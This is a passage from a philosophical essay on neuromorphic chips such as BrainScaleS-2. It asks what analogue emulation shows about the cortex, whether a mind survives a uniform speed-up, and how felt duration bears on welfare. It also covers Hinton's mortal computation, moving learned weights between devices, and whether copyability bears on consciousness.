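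Silicon neurons support Parker's view. Warming a neuron makes its channels open and close faster, whereas warming BrainScaleS-2 upsets its calibration. To learn how a fever affects the cortex, a numerical simulation that speeds up the channels by a measured factor would be a better guide than the chip, even though the chip has a physical voltage, as the cell does.

The Pong experiment gives Morgan's point some support, however. The chip's noise provided variability that the equivalent simulation lacked and needed in order to learn. But that noise came from the electronics, not from ion channels and unreliable synapses. The finding that carries over is that this learning rule needs some variability, which a simulation with added noise also shows.

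### What a run on BrainScaleS can establish

Karim Thébault's *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) uses a standard distinction between internal validity, which means that a result is true of the system in the laboratory, and external validity, which means that it also holds for the target. Suppose a network on BrainScaleS settles into a slow rhythm. Before drawing any conclusion about the cortex, the experimenter has to check that the rhythm comes from the model and not from lost synapses or the chip's fixed delays, usually by simulating the same network numerically. If the chip and the simulation agree, the run shows that the model's equations produce the rhythm.

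The simulation alone could have shown that much. The chip adds noise and device mismatch, as the water tank added turbulence and viscosity, and so provides evidence that the rhythm survives them. Some features of a network survive much better than others. In the large random network that Petrovici and colleagues simulated, the average firing rate could be called robust, but the spread of rates between neurons could not.

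Tuning can undermine this kind of evidence. If a researcher has adjusted the neurons' thresholds to correct their firing rates, a good match in rates shows only that the adjustment worked, so a robustness test has to use features that nobody tuned.

Dardashti and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns variation within one type of system, from universality across different types. Mismatch tests only robustness, because every circuit on the chip approximates the same AdEx equations with slightly different parameters. To test universality, a researcher could run the network on Neurogrid, whose neurons don't follow the AdEx equations, and then simulate it with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. If the rhythm appears every time, it matters less whether AdEx describes cortical cells exactly. The rhythm could still depend on something that all three models leave out, such as the chemicals that alter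 how neurons respond.

Dardashti and colleagues also proved that, other things being equal, an analogue experiment gives more support when scientists are less sure of the model of the laboratory system. Engineers understand their circuits well and can check them against a simulation. By this reasoning, another successful run on a calibrated chip should change our beliefs about the cortex very little.

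### What would make it evidence about the cortex

The counterpart of step 2 is the claim that the model describes cortical neurons. Physiologists can test this by using the model to predict recordings, as Abu-Hassan and colleagues did for rat neurons whose synapses they had blocked. To support a claim about working cortex, the model would have to predict spikes while thousands of synapses are active.

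Senk's test with averaged weights showed that a network can match the usual firing statistics even when its synapses are wrong. Only measurements of real connections can rule out such errors in the wiring.

The most useful evidence would come from a test for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the rhythm on the chip stops when the user switches off the adaptation current, the w in the AdEx equations, and a physiologist finds a similar rhythm in a slice of cortex. Adaptation might cause the cortical rhythm, but so might something else, such as delayed inhibition. The physiologist could then block the potassium channels that carry much of the adaptation current in those cells to see whether the rhythm stops.

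Here are some made-up numbers. The physiologist starts out thinking that adaptation is 50% likely to be the cause.

| Observation in the slice | Likelihood if adaptation is the cause | Likelihood otherwise | Probability of adaptation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rhythm occurs | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The rhythm stops when the channels are blocked | 80% | 20% | 82% |

The resemblance between chip and slice is very weak evidence, because other mechanisms would produce the rhythm almost as often. The drug experiment is much stronger evidence, although it would be weaker if the drug also affected other channels. In both rows, the evidence about the cortex comes from the slice. The chip supplies the prediction and shows that it doesn't depend on finely tuned parameters. Because the chip is fast, the researcher can also try many settings first and pick an experiment that would distinguish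 between the explanations.

A physiologist can put an electrode into a neuron, inject the same current that a silicon neuron received, and compare the voltages. Steinhauer could measure both sides of the sonic horizon in his analogue black hole, but nobody can put an instrument inside a real one or switch off part of its physics. Crowther and colleagues define an analogue experiment as one whose target is inaccessible in the relevant respect. They contrast it with using an electrical circuit to study a pendulum's resonance, where physicists can check that the pendulum obeys the same equation. For questions about voltages and spikes, a silicon neuron is like that circuit, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply.

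Nobody can yet record every neuron and synapse in a human cortex at once, so a claim about the whole cortex has to extrapolate from the parts that physiologists have tested. Scientists often extrapolate in this way. Dardashti and colleagues mention researchers who measured how well iron conducts heat at the pressures and temperatures of the Earth's core, which no one can visit. Those researchers used real iron, but a silicon neuron is made of a different material from the cells it emulates, so it needs more checks against living cells before anyone relies on it where such checks are impossible.

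Consciousness is harder to confirm because we have to infer from brains to chips, rather than from chips to brains, and we can't check the conclusion with an electrode. A chip built to reproduce a brain's spikes would do so whether or not it felt anything, so matching spikes alone would not be evidence that the chip is conscious. The same applies to the reports in Chalmers's replacement series.

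## Whether a mind survives a uniform change of speed

If someone managed to emulate a conscious brain on hardware like BrainScaleS-2, the emulation would run about a thousand times faster than the original. Assuming it was conscious too, it might have the same kind of mind as the original and yet fit more experience into each second, or be unable to cope with the world around it. People who argue about speed often establish something about the kind of mind, the amount of experience or the ability to cope, and then treat the other two as settled.

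### The invariance argument

A network whose time constants, delays and inputs all speed up by the same factor goes through the same states in the same order. The invariance argument extends this to minds:

1. Suppose that every process in a brain, and every signal that reaches it, becomes 1,000 times faster.
2. The brain still passes through the same states in the same order, and a process that used to take twice as long as another still does.
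3. To notice the change, the brain would need some state that it didn't have before, such as a feeling of haste or a mismatch with a remembered rhythm.
4. It has no such state, so nothing inside the brain could reveal the change.
5. If a mind depends only on the order and relative duration of brain processes, the mind is the same.

For example, if a drummer who taps twice a second were sped up 1,000 times, they would tap 2,000 times a second by an outside clock. But the processes they use to judge tempo would also run 1,000 times faster, so the tempo would seem right to them.

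Step 4 is hard to deny, but it covers only what the brain could detect. As in Chalmers's replacement series, the brain's reports would be the same whether or not its experience had changed. Step 5 therefore depends on its "if" clause, which is a substantial claim about minds.

### Processes that don't keep up

Numerical simulation satisfies step 1 almost automatically, except for signals from outside, because a program measures every duration in time steps. In the fruit fly model, a spike takes 18 steps to arrive, however fast the computer runs. In an analog circuit, each duration has its own physical cause, so the designer has to shorten each one separately. The delays between BrainScaleS-2 chips don't shrink with the membrane time constants, and the learning processors run on their own clocks. The invariance argument therefore applies better to an accelerated simulation than to an accelerated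 emulation.

Nobody could speed up a living brain in this way. The time molecules take to diffuse across a gap is proportional to the square of its width, so a thousandfold speed-up would need gaps about 32 times narrower. If each spike still used the same energy, a brain that runs on 17 watts would need 17 kilowatts. Charging the membranes in a thousandth of the time would also take currents 1,000 times larger. A changing current induces a voltage in nearby conductors in proportion to how fast it changes. Because the currents would be 1,000 times larger and would rise and fall 1,000 times faster, this voltage would grow a millionfold, while the voltages across membranes stayed the same.

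The speed of light sets another limit. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky put the fastest nerve signals at 150 metres a second. They think someone could build a brain that works a million times faster without shrinking it. Its fastest signals would then have to travel at half the speed of light, so a further uniform speed-up could at most double the brain's speed unless the brain also shrank.

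An emulation can avoid the problem with chemistry by leaving the chemistry out, but this may omit something that matters. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* lists processes that affect when neurons fire, including the movement of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. If an artificial brain's membranes ran 1,000 times faster while adenosine built up at its usual pace, the sleepiness of a 16-hour day would take nearly two years of the brain's own time to develop, and its mind would surely notice the difference.

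Like Chirimuuta, the post argues that a simplified description of neurons probably leaves out too much. One commenter replies that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, since the brain has enough redundancy to compute much the same thing without it. Neither side can yet measure how much detail a mind needs. The invariance argument requires every process that turns out to matter to speed up as well.

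Relativity provides one real case in which all processes change speed together. On a spaceship that passes the Earth at 87% of the speed of light, all processes, including chemistry, electromagnetism and clocks, run at half their usual rate as measured from Earth. No measurement confined to the ship can detect the slowdown, and few people would doubt that the crew's minds are unchanged. An emulation's speed-up is different because a clock next to the chip keeps its ordinary rate.

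### A world that seems to stand still

The outside world doesn't speed up with an emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain, running at 1,000 times normal speed with a video camera for eyes. When someone drops a mug, the upload finishes reading the morning newspaper and sends some emails before the mug lands. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which is seven and a half minutes for the upload.

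A note of 440 hertz would reach the upload as 0.44 cycles per second of its own time, far below the range that people hear as a tone. Unless its designers converted the signal, the upload would receive speech as slow changes in pressure instead of slow words. Because such a mind would have quite different experiences from the original, the invariance argument applies only if the surroundings are accelerated too, like those of the virtual bee on BrainScaleS-2, or if the brain is cut off from them, as in a dream.

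In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argued that intelligence depends on keeping pace with one's surroundings. He called speed "of the essence" because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. But he added that only relative speed matters, so if all the relevant events in the universe took a hundred times longer, an intelligence could be a hundred times slower without losing anything.

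Dennett also compared two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, because the slow one would need more than 11 days for a reaction that takes the fast one a second. Dennett thinks this is a good reason to call the fast machine literally a mind. If being a mind includes controlling behaviour, then slowing a mind down enough can stop it from being one. But if having thoughts or experiences is enough, the comparison shows only that the slow machine can't cope with our world, though it could cope with a slower one.

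Dennett suspected that if molecules inside each neuron did much of the brain's information processing, a chip might never be fast enough to simulate them in real time, even though signals travel much faster in its wires. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás objected that a neuron can't exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects would have to spread by slow diffusion before they could change a spike. Dennett conceded that the idea was "very likely forlorn". Accelerated chips don't settle the matter, because they run fast by modelling neurons' membranes and leaving out the molecules inside.

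### The luminous room

The man in Searle's Chinese room would work extremely slowly. Dennett cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that a brain carries out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man who did one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do one second of a brain's work. Searle held that this slowness makes no difference to whether something thinks.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) answered with a story set in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell had just proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this creates electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. Maxwell replies that the magnet is moving about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. The critic answers that frequency has nothing to do with it,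 since the room already contains everything essential to light according to the theory.

Maxwell is right, and the room contains very feeble light with a wavelength far too long for human eyes to see. The Churchlands conclude that a system can seem to lack something just because it is slow, and that Searle's intuition about the Chinese room is no evidence that symbols can't produce understanding. They agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but object that he treats as obvious something that only research could establish.

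Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replied that light has a causal physical explanation, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers except to bring about a program's next step. He granted that the analogy would hold if the Churchlands meant the physics of the machine that runs the program, but then it would no longer support the view he was attacking, that the physics doesn't matter.

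Searle's concession matters more for silicon neurons than for programs. If an emulation could be conscious because of its voltages and currents, then its consciousness would depend on the machine's physics, and in physics absolute speed can matter. Light, for example, carries energy in packets whose size is proportional to its frequency, so a wave at one cycle a second can't trigger the pigments in an eye, however strong it is. If consciousness depended on a similar effect with its own fixed frequency, a uniform change in the speed of neurons could remove it. The luminous room gives no reason to think that consciousness depends on such an effect, but it is a counterexample to the idea that only relative timing ever matters.

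### The time grain of experience

Many functionalists, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, think step 5 needs little defence. Kanai and Ma describe a system's organisation in discrete steps, so a machine that takes a microsecond over each step can have the same organisation as one that takes a year. If the two machines have the same organisation at the chosen level of detail, Kanai and Ma's theory implies that they have the same conscious properties.

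Critics of computational theories count this indifference to time as a defect. The cognitive scientists Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that thinking happens in real time, so an adequate theory must describe how mental processes unfold in time as well as which ones occur. Defenders of computational theories reply that they can add the duration of each operation to the model. That is enough to explain human reaction times, but it doesn't settle whether a machine whose operations took different amounts of time would have a different mind.

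Integrated information theory has a rule about time. Tononi and Koch hold that experience flows at one particular speed, with each experience lasting perhaps a hundred milliseconds, and that a person doesn't also have separate streams of microsecond and hour-long experiences. To find the right time scale, or grain, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares descriptions of the same system that use different units, such as molecules, neurons or brain regions, and shorter or longer time steps. It selects the grain at which the system has the most cause-and-effect power that its parts don't have separately. *Integrated information theory* (2026) gives the same rule.

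Suppose two units affect each other about every 10 milliseconds. They barely influence each other over a 1-millisecond step, and over a one-second step noise erases most traces of what each one did. The measure therefore peaks at a step of around 10 milliseconds. If both the units and the noise become 1,000 times faster, the peak moves to 10 microseconds but keeps the same height, because each unit affects the other exactly as much as before.

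Integrated information theory therefore seems to support the invariance argument if the speed-up is perfectly uniform. Experiences last about a hundred milliseconds in human brains, and would last a tenth of a millisecond in a brain running a thousand times faster. But if some parts of a chip keep their old pace, integrated information may peak at a different timescale, and the theory then doesn't guarantee that the experience is the same.

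*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) objects that integrated information could be equally high at several grains. The theory would then give no basis for choosing between them, and it couldn't determine how fast such a system's experience flows, even at the system's normal speed.

### Slowing down and stopping

If the invariance argument works for faster brains, it works for slower ones too. Huxley's hand calculation of a spike took several million times longer than the spike, and a brain calculated at that rate would need months for one second of thought. Most people find it harder to believe in a mind this slow than in a fast one, but the luminous room thought experiment gives a reason to distrust that reaction.

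A numerical simulation can also stop completely. If a computer saves every number, stays off for a year and then continues, the next step is the same as it would have been without the break. The simulated person would have no memory of a gap, just as the brain in the invariance argument could not detect a change of speed. An analog emulation can't pause this way because its membrane voltages keep decaying. With a time constant of 20 microseconds and no input, a membrane loses more than 99% of its voltage above rest in 100 microseconds.

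Digital and analog machines also slow down differently. When an engineer halves a digital processor's clock rate, each transistor switches about as quickly as before, but with a longer pause before the next tick. In an analog circuit slowed by reducing its leak conductance and currents, the voltage rises more slowly, without pauses. A functionalist who cares only about the order of the steps can ignore this difference, but anyone who measures how long an experience lasts in real time has to decide whether a simulated pain continues during the pauses.

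### How much fits into a second

The table shows how much of a brain's processing fits into a given time. Its last column is based on a case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which an upload commits a crime and receives a four-year prison sentence.

| Speed relative to a brain | Processing in one outside second | Processing in one outside day | Outside time until the upload has processed four years |
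|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1 millisecond | 86 seconds | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 16.7 minutes | 2.7 years | 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 2 minutes |

If the court meant four calendar years, an upload sped up by a factor of 1,000 would serve 4,000 subjective years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether, when a fast AI and a human are both in pain, it is more urgent to help the AI because it suffers more during each second of delay. They formulate a principle that subjective duration is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters morally, but they say explicitly that they don't argue for it.

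They distinguish subjective duration from a mistaken sense of time. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer, but it probably doesn't change how fast neurons carry out their basic operations. An accelerated upload does carry out more of those operations per second.

Animals may also differ in this respect, though much less. Rethink Priorities estimates that the subjective experience of time typically varies between species by a factor of at most about 100, with humans near the middle. On that estimate, no animal's experience runs much more than ten times faster than ours, so a factor of 1,000 would be far outside the natural range.

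A lot depends on whether the table measures experience or only processing. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued, partly on the basis of speed, that digital minds could have far greater capacities for well-being than humans and might account for most future well-being. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, points out that the argument from speed assumes felt duration, rather than clock time, is the right measure of a good or bad experience.

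### Lee on the missing measure

Lee's *Subjective Duration* (2013) starts from an intuition that favours felt duration. You have to choose between two one-hour periods of pain, equally intense throughout, and someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain just before one of them. Intuitively, you should avoid the sped-up hour because it will be like two hours of ordinary pain.

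Lee argues that nothing in the experience itself supports this choice. On his view, a stream of consciousness consists of brief experiences, each of which can present events as lasting some time. A longer stretch has no felt quality beyond those of the brief experiences in it. Suppose that Slowly's brain runs twice as fast as Quickly's, so that events seem slower to Slowly, and both are in equally intense pain for five minutes by the clock. At every moment they feel the same pain. Slowly may think more thoughts in that time, and the pain may seem longer afterwards, but these are facts about Slowly's other mental states and not about the pain.

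The same reasoning makes clock time look irrelevant. Each moment of a five-minute pain can be paired with a moment of a fifteen-minute pain that feels exactly like it. Lee concludes that if duration by the clock isn't part of how an experience feels, the two pains don't differ in themselves. That leaves only how long a pain seems in retrospect, which Lee admits is a poor measure of how bad it was. Making someone remember a long pain as short hardly makes the pain itself better.

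Lee also denies that felt duration is just the amount of information passing through the mind. Hearing distinguishes events in time more finely than vision does, yet time doesn't pass more slowly for sounds. Closing your eyes removes much information without making time speed up. This counts against reading the table's figures directly as amounts of felt time. The upload completes 16.7 minutes' worth of processing in a second, but concluding that it suffers for 16.7 minutes requires a further argument.

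Lee accepts these conclusions, although they leave hedonists, who value outcomes by their pleasure and pain, without a clear way to add up pleasure or pain. Someone else could reasonably take them as evidence against his view of experience, because the claim that fifteen minutes of pain are worse than five is more obvious than the claim that experience consists of self-contained moments.

### Mogensen's case against felt duration

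Mogensen accepts the obvious judgement that longer pains are worse, but argues that felt duration does not matter in itself on any account of it that we know of. He examines two accounts that he finds plausible.

One account explains felt duration by how fast we think compared with how fast outside events happen. This fits reports from accidents, such as one driver's report that a few seconds seemed like five minutes when the steering failed at 60 miles an hour. On this account, an emulation in an equally accelerated virtual world wouldn't have longer felt durations, since its thoughts would keep their usual speed relative to its surroundings. Mogensen doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to the surroundings.

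The other account divides experience into frames, like a film, and measures felt duration by counting them. Mogensen objects that a mind could have continuous experience, with no separate frames to count. If we treated each unbroken stretch as one frame, eight hours of continuous pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second of it.

More frames could make pain worse if we were briefly unconscious between them, because the extra frames might fill some of the gaps with pain. But if each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling all the gaps multiplies the pain by only 1 + y/x. With 50 milliseconds of each, the pain could at most double. Uniform acceleration wouldn't have even this effect, because it shortens the frames and the gaps by the same factor. In this scenario, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

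Many people find the case of simulated lives more persuasive. Mogensen imagines that researchers have a record of every neural event in the life of a woman, Simone. After her death, they use it to run conscious simulations of her life, some in under an hour and others over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same thoughts and feelings in the same order. It seems natural to say that each life contains the same amount of happiness and suffering, and therefore that clock time doesn't matter.

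Mogensen replies that the lives seem equal only if we match their moments in a way that already favours subjective time. If we match them by clock time instead, one simulated Simone may be a child when another is old. It is also not enough that some way of matching exists. For a mind with almost no memory, a constant pain lasting one second can be matched, moment by moment, with the same pain lasting two seconds, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

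This reply is less damaging than it looks. If the mind with the constant pain runs at the same speed in both cases, it goes through twice as many neural events in two seconds as in one, so the events in the two cases can't be matched one to one in a way that preserves their causal pattern. In Simone's case they can. A defender of felt duration could therefore count causal events instead of seconds or feelings, which is roughly what the table does. Mogensen could still ask why a pain's badness should depend on the number of events, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

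But measuring by the clock also has awkward results. Someone who simulated a lifetime of agony in an hour would have caused only an hour's worth of pain, and could make a happy simulated life better just by running it more slowly. On a digital computer, the slower run would contain the same switching events with longer pauses between them. The extra hours add nothing unless there is experience during the pauses, and in that case a simulated mind paused in the middle of a painful step might go on suffering until the computer loses power.

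## Mortal computation and what cannot be copied between chips

Weights learned on an analog chip suit that chip's mismatched circuits, and engineers usually use calibration to reduce this dependence. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed accepting it. Learning would exploit the quirks of one device, and the learned weights would be useless on any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware", a phrase that Kleiner (2024) quotes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*.

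The benefit of mortal computation would be lower energy use. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that different machines can run exactly the same model. Analog hardware that learns could avoid both requirements. Ororbia and Friston (2023) add in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. That is a reason to keep memory next to the processor, but Loihi 2 does this with weights that anyone can copy.

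### Learning without a model of the circuit

Programmers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final error. For a weight in an early layer, the calculation multiplies together the slopes of the later units, which are how steeply their outputs respond to their inputs. On an analog chip, nobody knows these slopes exactly. If five circuits in a row are each 15% steeper than the model assumes, the weight's real effect is about twice the calculated one (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). If the error were the same on every path through the chip, it would only change the speed of learning. But it varies between paths, so training can change the wrong weights most. In-the-loop training reduces the problem but still needs an approximate model of the circuits.

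Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward calculation. The network runs forwards twice, once with a real example and once with a false one, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real example and weakly to the false one. Suppose a layer's score is the sum of its units' squared activities, and unit j has the activity

y_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ji x_i)

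While the unit is active, increasing w_ji raises the score at a rate of 2 y_j x_i. In simplified form, the rule adds a small multiple of y_j x_i to the weight for a real example and subtracts it for a false one. The chip can measure both activities, x_i and y_j. If a circuit amplifies 15% too much, the measured y_j already includes the excess, and the weight still changes in the right direction.

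*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports training a physical memristor array with a method from this family. The array learned a four-class task on pictures of bears and, after a complete reset, another on pictures of birds.

Other learning rules also use the circuit's own behaviour to find the weight changes. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe equilibrium propagation, in which the circuit settles once freely and once with its outputs pushed slightly towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference in squared voltage across its component between the two runs. Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, simulated a circuit whose connections have the same strength in both directions. When they ran it a second time with the error as its input,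 it produced the required weight changes to within 1.9%.

### Teaching a second device

Because the weights are useless on any other device, Hinton suggests passing on knowledge by distillation, in which a new device learns to imitate the old one's outputs. For example, the old device might rate a picture as 90% likely to be a sneaker, 9% a sandal and 1% a bag. The new device adjusts its weights until it gives similar percentages. It learns more from these percentages than from the label "sneaker" alone, because they also show which mistakes are reasonable.

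Distillation transfers only what appears in the outputs for the training examples, so the two devices may respond differently to other inputs. Many sets of weights can also give the same outputs, so the devices may work differently inside. Distillation also takes time, because the learning device has to work through one example after another, whereas the 1,024 weights of the Pong network would fit into a 768-byte file. In the abstract for a lecture at the University of Toronto, Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

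In a podcast quoted by CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton explains that copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then all adopt the average of their changes. Analog devices can't share knowledge this way, because the same weight has different effects on different chips. Hinton had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, but partly because of this drawback, he now thinks that digital systems have something "much better than our brains". Noema reports his prediction that digital computation will one day prevail.

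In June 2026, Hinton told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that today's AI models are already conscious. Those models run on digital hardware, so he doesn't treat mortality as a requirement for having a mind.

### What it costs to move the weights

Several groups have measured how much worse a network performs when its weights move to different circuits. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports the accuracy of the handwriting network on the BrainScaleS wafer before any retraining there. Wunderlich and colleagues did the equivalent within one chip by shuffling which physical neuron played each part in the Pong network, so that the learned weights acted on circuits they didn't suit. Jin and Chaffey copied weights for classifying iris flowers by species from software into simulated circuits whose transistors had random threshold errors.

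Zhang, Li and colleagues used memristors to turn spoken digits into patterns of current, and trained only the weights that read these patterns (*Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, 2026). They then applied the weights to a different memristor. Xi, Ji and colleagues ran one trained network on optical, electronic and acoustic hardware (*Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, 2026).

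| Experiment | Before the move | After the move | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, BrainScaleS wafer | 97% (software) | 72% | 95%, retrained |
| Pong, Wunderlich and colleagues | 85% | 47% | 81%, retrained |
| Irises, Jin and Chaffey, four worst circuits | 90% (software) | 53–63% | 88–96%, retrained |
| Spoken digits, Zhang and colleagues | 88% | 13.8% | 89.4%, weights trained on several devices |
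| Clothing, Xi and colleagues | 98.4% (numerical model) | 97.6–98.4% | None needed |

The losses range from almost nothing to almost everything, since guessing would get 10% of the spoken digits right. Even a large loss can leave much of the learning intact, as on the wafer, where slight changes to the weights were enough to repair the damage.

The designer partly controls how mortal a network is, because larger transistors make its weights easier to copy. The four worst circuits in Jin and Chaffey's simulation had threshold errors of 3 or 5 millivolts, which represented small transistors. With errors of 1.3 millivolts, typical of the larger transistors in their design, the copied weights classified 28 of 30 test flowers correctly, one more than the original software.

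Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to train one set of weights on the responses of several memristors, without retraining on the new one. The weights therefore had to rely on what the devices had in common. This gives up Hinton's idea of exploiting each device's quirks, but it did not reduce accuracy in this test. Weights learned on one imperfect chip can also work on another. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, a 2023 study, models trained on the chip kept their accuracy after a transfer to another chip, while models trained conventionally in software lost much of theirs.

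Xi and colleagues' network is easy to move because the device doesn't store the weights. A signal generator encodes the image and the weights as the strengths of different frequencies. A single component combines them, so there are no neighbouring circuits to be mismatched. An analog calculation can be as portable as a file if digital equipment supplies its weights.

Learned weights can stop working even when they stay on the same chip. Ulmann and colleagues note that weights stored in analog components may drift, so the network needs periodic retraining to keep its original behavior.

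### Kleiner's argument about consciousness

Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. The argument has four premises:

1. An immortal computation consists of reference computations, such as a processor's instructions, and any system that carries out the whole can also carry out those.
2. If consciousness is computation, there is some computation that every system capable of a given experience, such as pain, can carry out.
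3. Some animal feels pain but can't run the instruction set behind any programming language.
4. Programmers can write any computation of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) as a program, and all programs are immortal.

If the computation behind pain were a program, then by premise 1 the animal that carries it out could also run an instruction set. This contradicts premise 3, so the computation is not a program. By premise 4, it is therefore neither a Turing computation nor an immortal one.

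Premise 1 seems to be false. A chip built only for Bitcoin mining calculates the same function as a program on a laptop, but it can't run the laptop's instructions. Kleiner's reasoning implies that this calculation can't be a program, even though programmers have written many programs that do it. Kleiner could answer that the chip and the laptop carry out different computations with the same results, since the paper distinguishes a computation from the function it calculates. But then two laptops with different instruction sets also carry out different computations when they run the same program. If computations are that specific, a functionalist has little reason to accept premise 2, which requires every creature in pain to carry out the same computation.

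Premise 3 is also open to question. A mouse's neurons excite and inhibit one another, and combinations of these effects can work as logic gates. So an animal might be able to carry out the basic operations even though nobody can program it from outside.

Even if Kleiner's argument worked, it might not apply to Hinton's kind of hardware. Kleiner offers two readings of "mortal". A mortal computation could be a Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows, or one that goes beyond what Turing machines do. The proof fits only the second reading, because premise 4 makes every Turing computation immortal. Device mismatch fits the first reading better, because a mismatched silicon neuron follows the usual equations with slightly different numbers, and someone who measured those numbers could put them into a program. Ulmann and colleagues report that analog machines that must tolerate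 small disturbances can compute only what Turing machines can. Their finding is about the results of a computation rather than the process, which is the subject of Kleiner's claim, but it gives no reason to think that a chip's quirks take it beyond Turing computation.

Kleiner also leaves open that an immortal computation might realize a mortal one. In that case a program could be conscious after all.

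### Mortality as self-maintenance

Ororbia and Friston use "mortality" more broadly, arguing that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to a system's continued existence in surroundings that could destroy it. A living cell has to keep rebuilding the boundary between itself and the outside, and what it senses and does helps it do so. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia proposes starting the design of artificial systems from "prime directives", such as preserving the system's own identity and organization.

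A system's dependence on particular hardware is separate from its ability to maintain itself. The Pong network's weights suited one chip, but nothing the network did kept the chip running. A robot with an ordinary digital program can monitor its battery and return to a charger, yet its owner can copy the program to another robot. If self-maintenance matters to having a mind, as Bishop and Nasuto also suggest, then having weights that can't be copied doesn't make up for lacking it.

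### Noise and the diverging copy

In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), Corry Shores considers whether an emulated brain could continue a particular person's life. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had argued in 2008 that digital hardware is good enough because noise already blurs analog values, so a digital machine whose steps are finer than the blur loses nothing that matters. Shores replies with an "argument for noise", which holds that noise lets neurons try out new connections and that analog noise may do this better than digital noise. The brain's noise may also be wild, meaning that extreme events occur far more often than a bell curve predicts and effects return at unpredictable times. If so, an emulated brain would diverge from its original, perhaps greatly.

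Wunderlich and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that analog noise is better for learning. Once they added noise to their digital simulation, it learned faster and played better than the chip, partly because the simulated neurons were identical.

Shores is probably right that copies would diverge, but even identical digital copies do so as soon as they receive different input, without wild noise or analog circuits. Shores's example of a slot machine suggests why divergence need not make a copy bad. A slot machine's most important property is that it is unpredictable, so a faithful copy produces its own unpredictable results. If the copy always gave the same results as the original, its owner could use it to predict the original. By the same reasoning, a copied brain could start out as a good copy and later become a different individual.

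### Backing up a mind

To back up a mind on a chip like BrainScaleS-2, an engineer would have to consider its stored weights and settings, its momentary voltages, and the fixed deviations of its circuits. Software can read the weights and settings, but the voltages vanish within microseconds. Reloading the weights on the same chip, at the same temperature, would restore what the network had learned but not what it was doing when it stopped. Losing that activity might not matter much, since people are still themselves when they wake from deep anaesthesia.

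Moving the network to another chip is harder because that chip's circuits deviate differently. The engineer could retrain the network there, as Wunderlich and colleagues did after shuffling the neurons, and recover most of its performance. Whether the same mind would survive depends on the standard. Shores cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and a process, which implies that a slightly altered pattern is at least a close continuation of that person. Bostrom and Sandberg say that an emulation captures an individual brain if its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. A retrained copy could pass this test even with different weights.

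Distillation is riskier because the new chip may work differently inside. Anyone who ties consciousness to a system's inner organization, as Kanai and Ma do, couldn't assume that the original's experience had carried over. Another option is to measure every circuit's deviations and simulate the chip numerically. This would be feasible for 512 neurons but hardly for billions, and Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether such a simulation would have a mind.

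### Whether being unique is a sign of a mind

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) argues that software can never be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas organisms are unique individuals that change irreversibly. If uniqueness were what mattered, the case for a mind would be stronger for mortal hardware than for a digital simulation.

But no two rocks are exactly alike, and a memristor that recognizes spoken digits gains no conscious experience from having weights that fail on another memristor. A mind doesn't seem to need uniqueness either. If someone invented a perfect brain scanner tomorrow, everyone would become copyable, but nothing in their heads would have changed, so it would be strange if they stopped being conscious. Being hard to copy is therefore an engineering fact about a system and the tools available.

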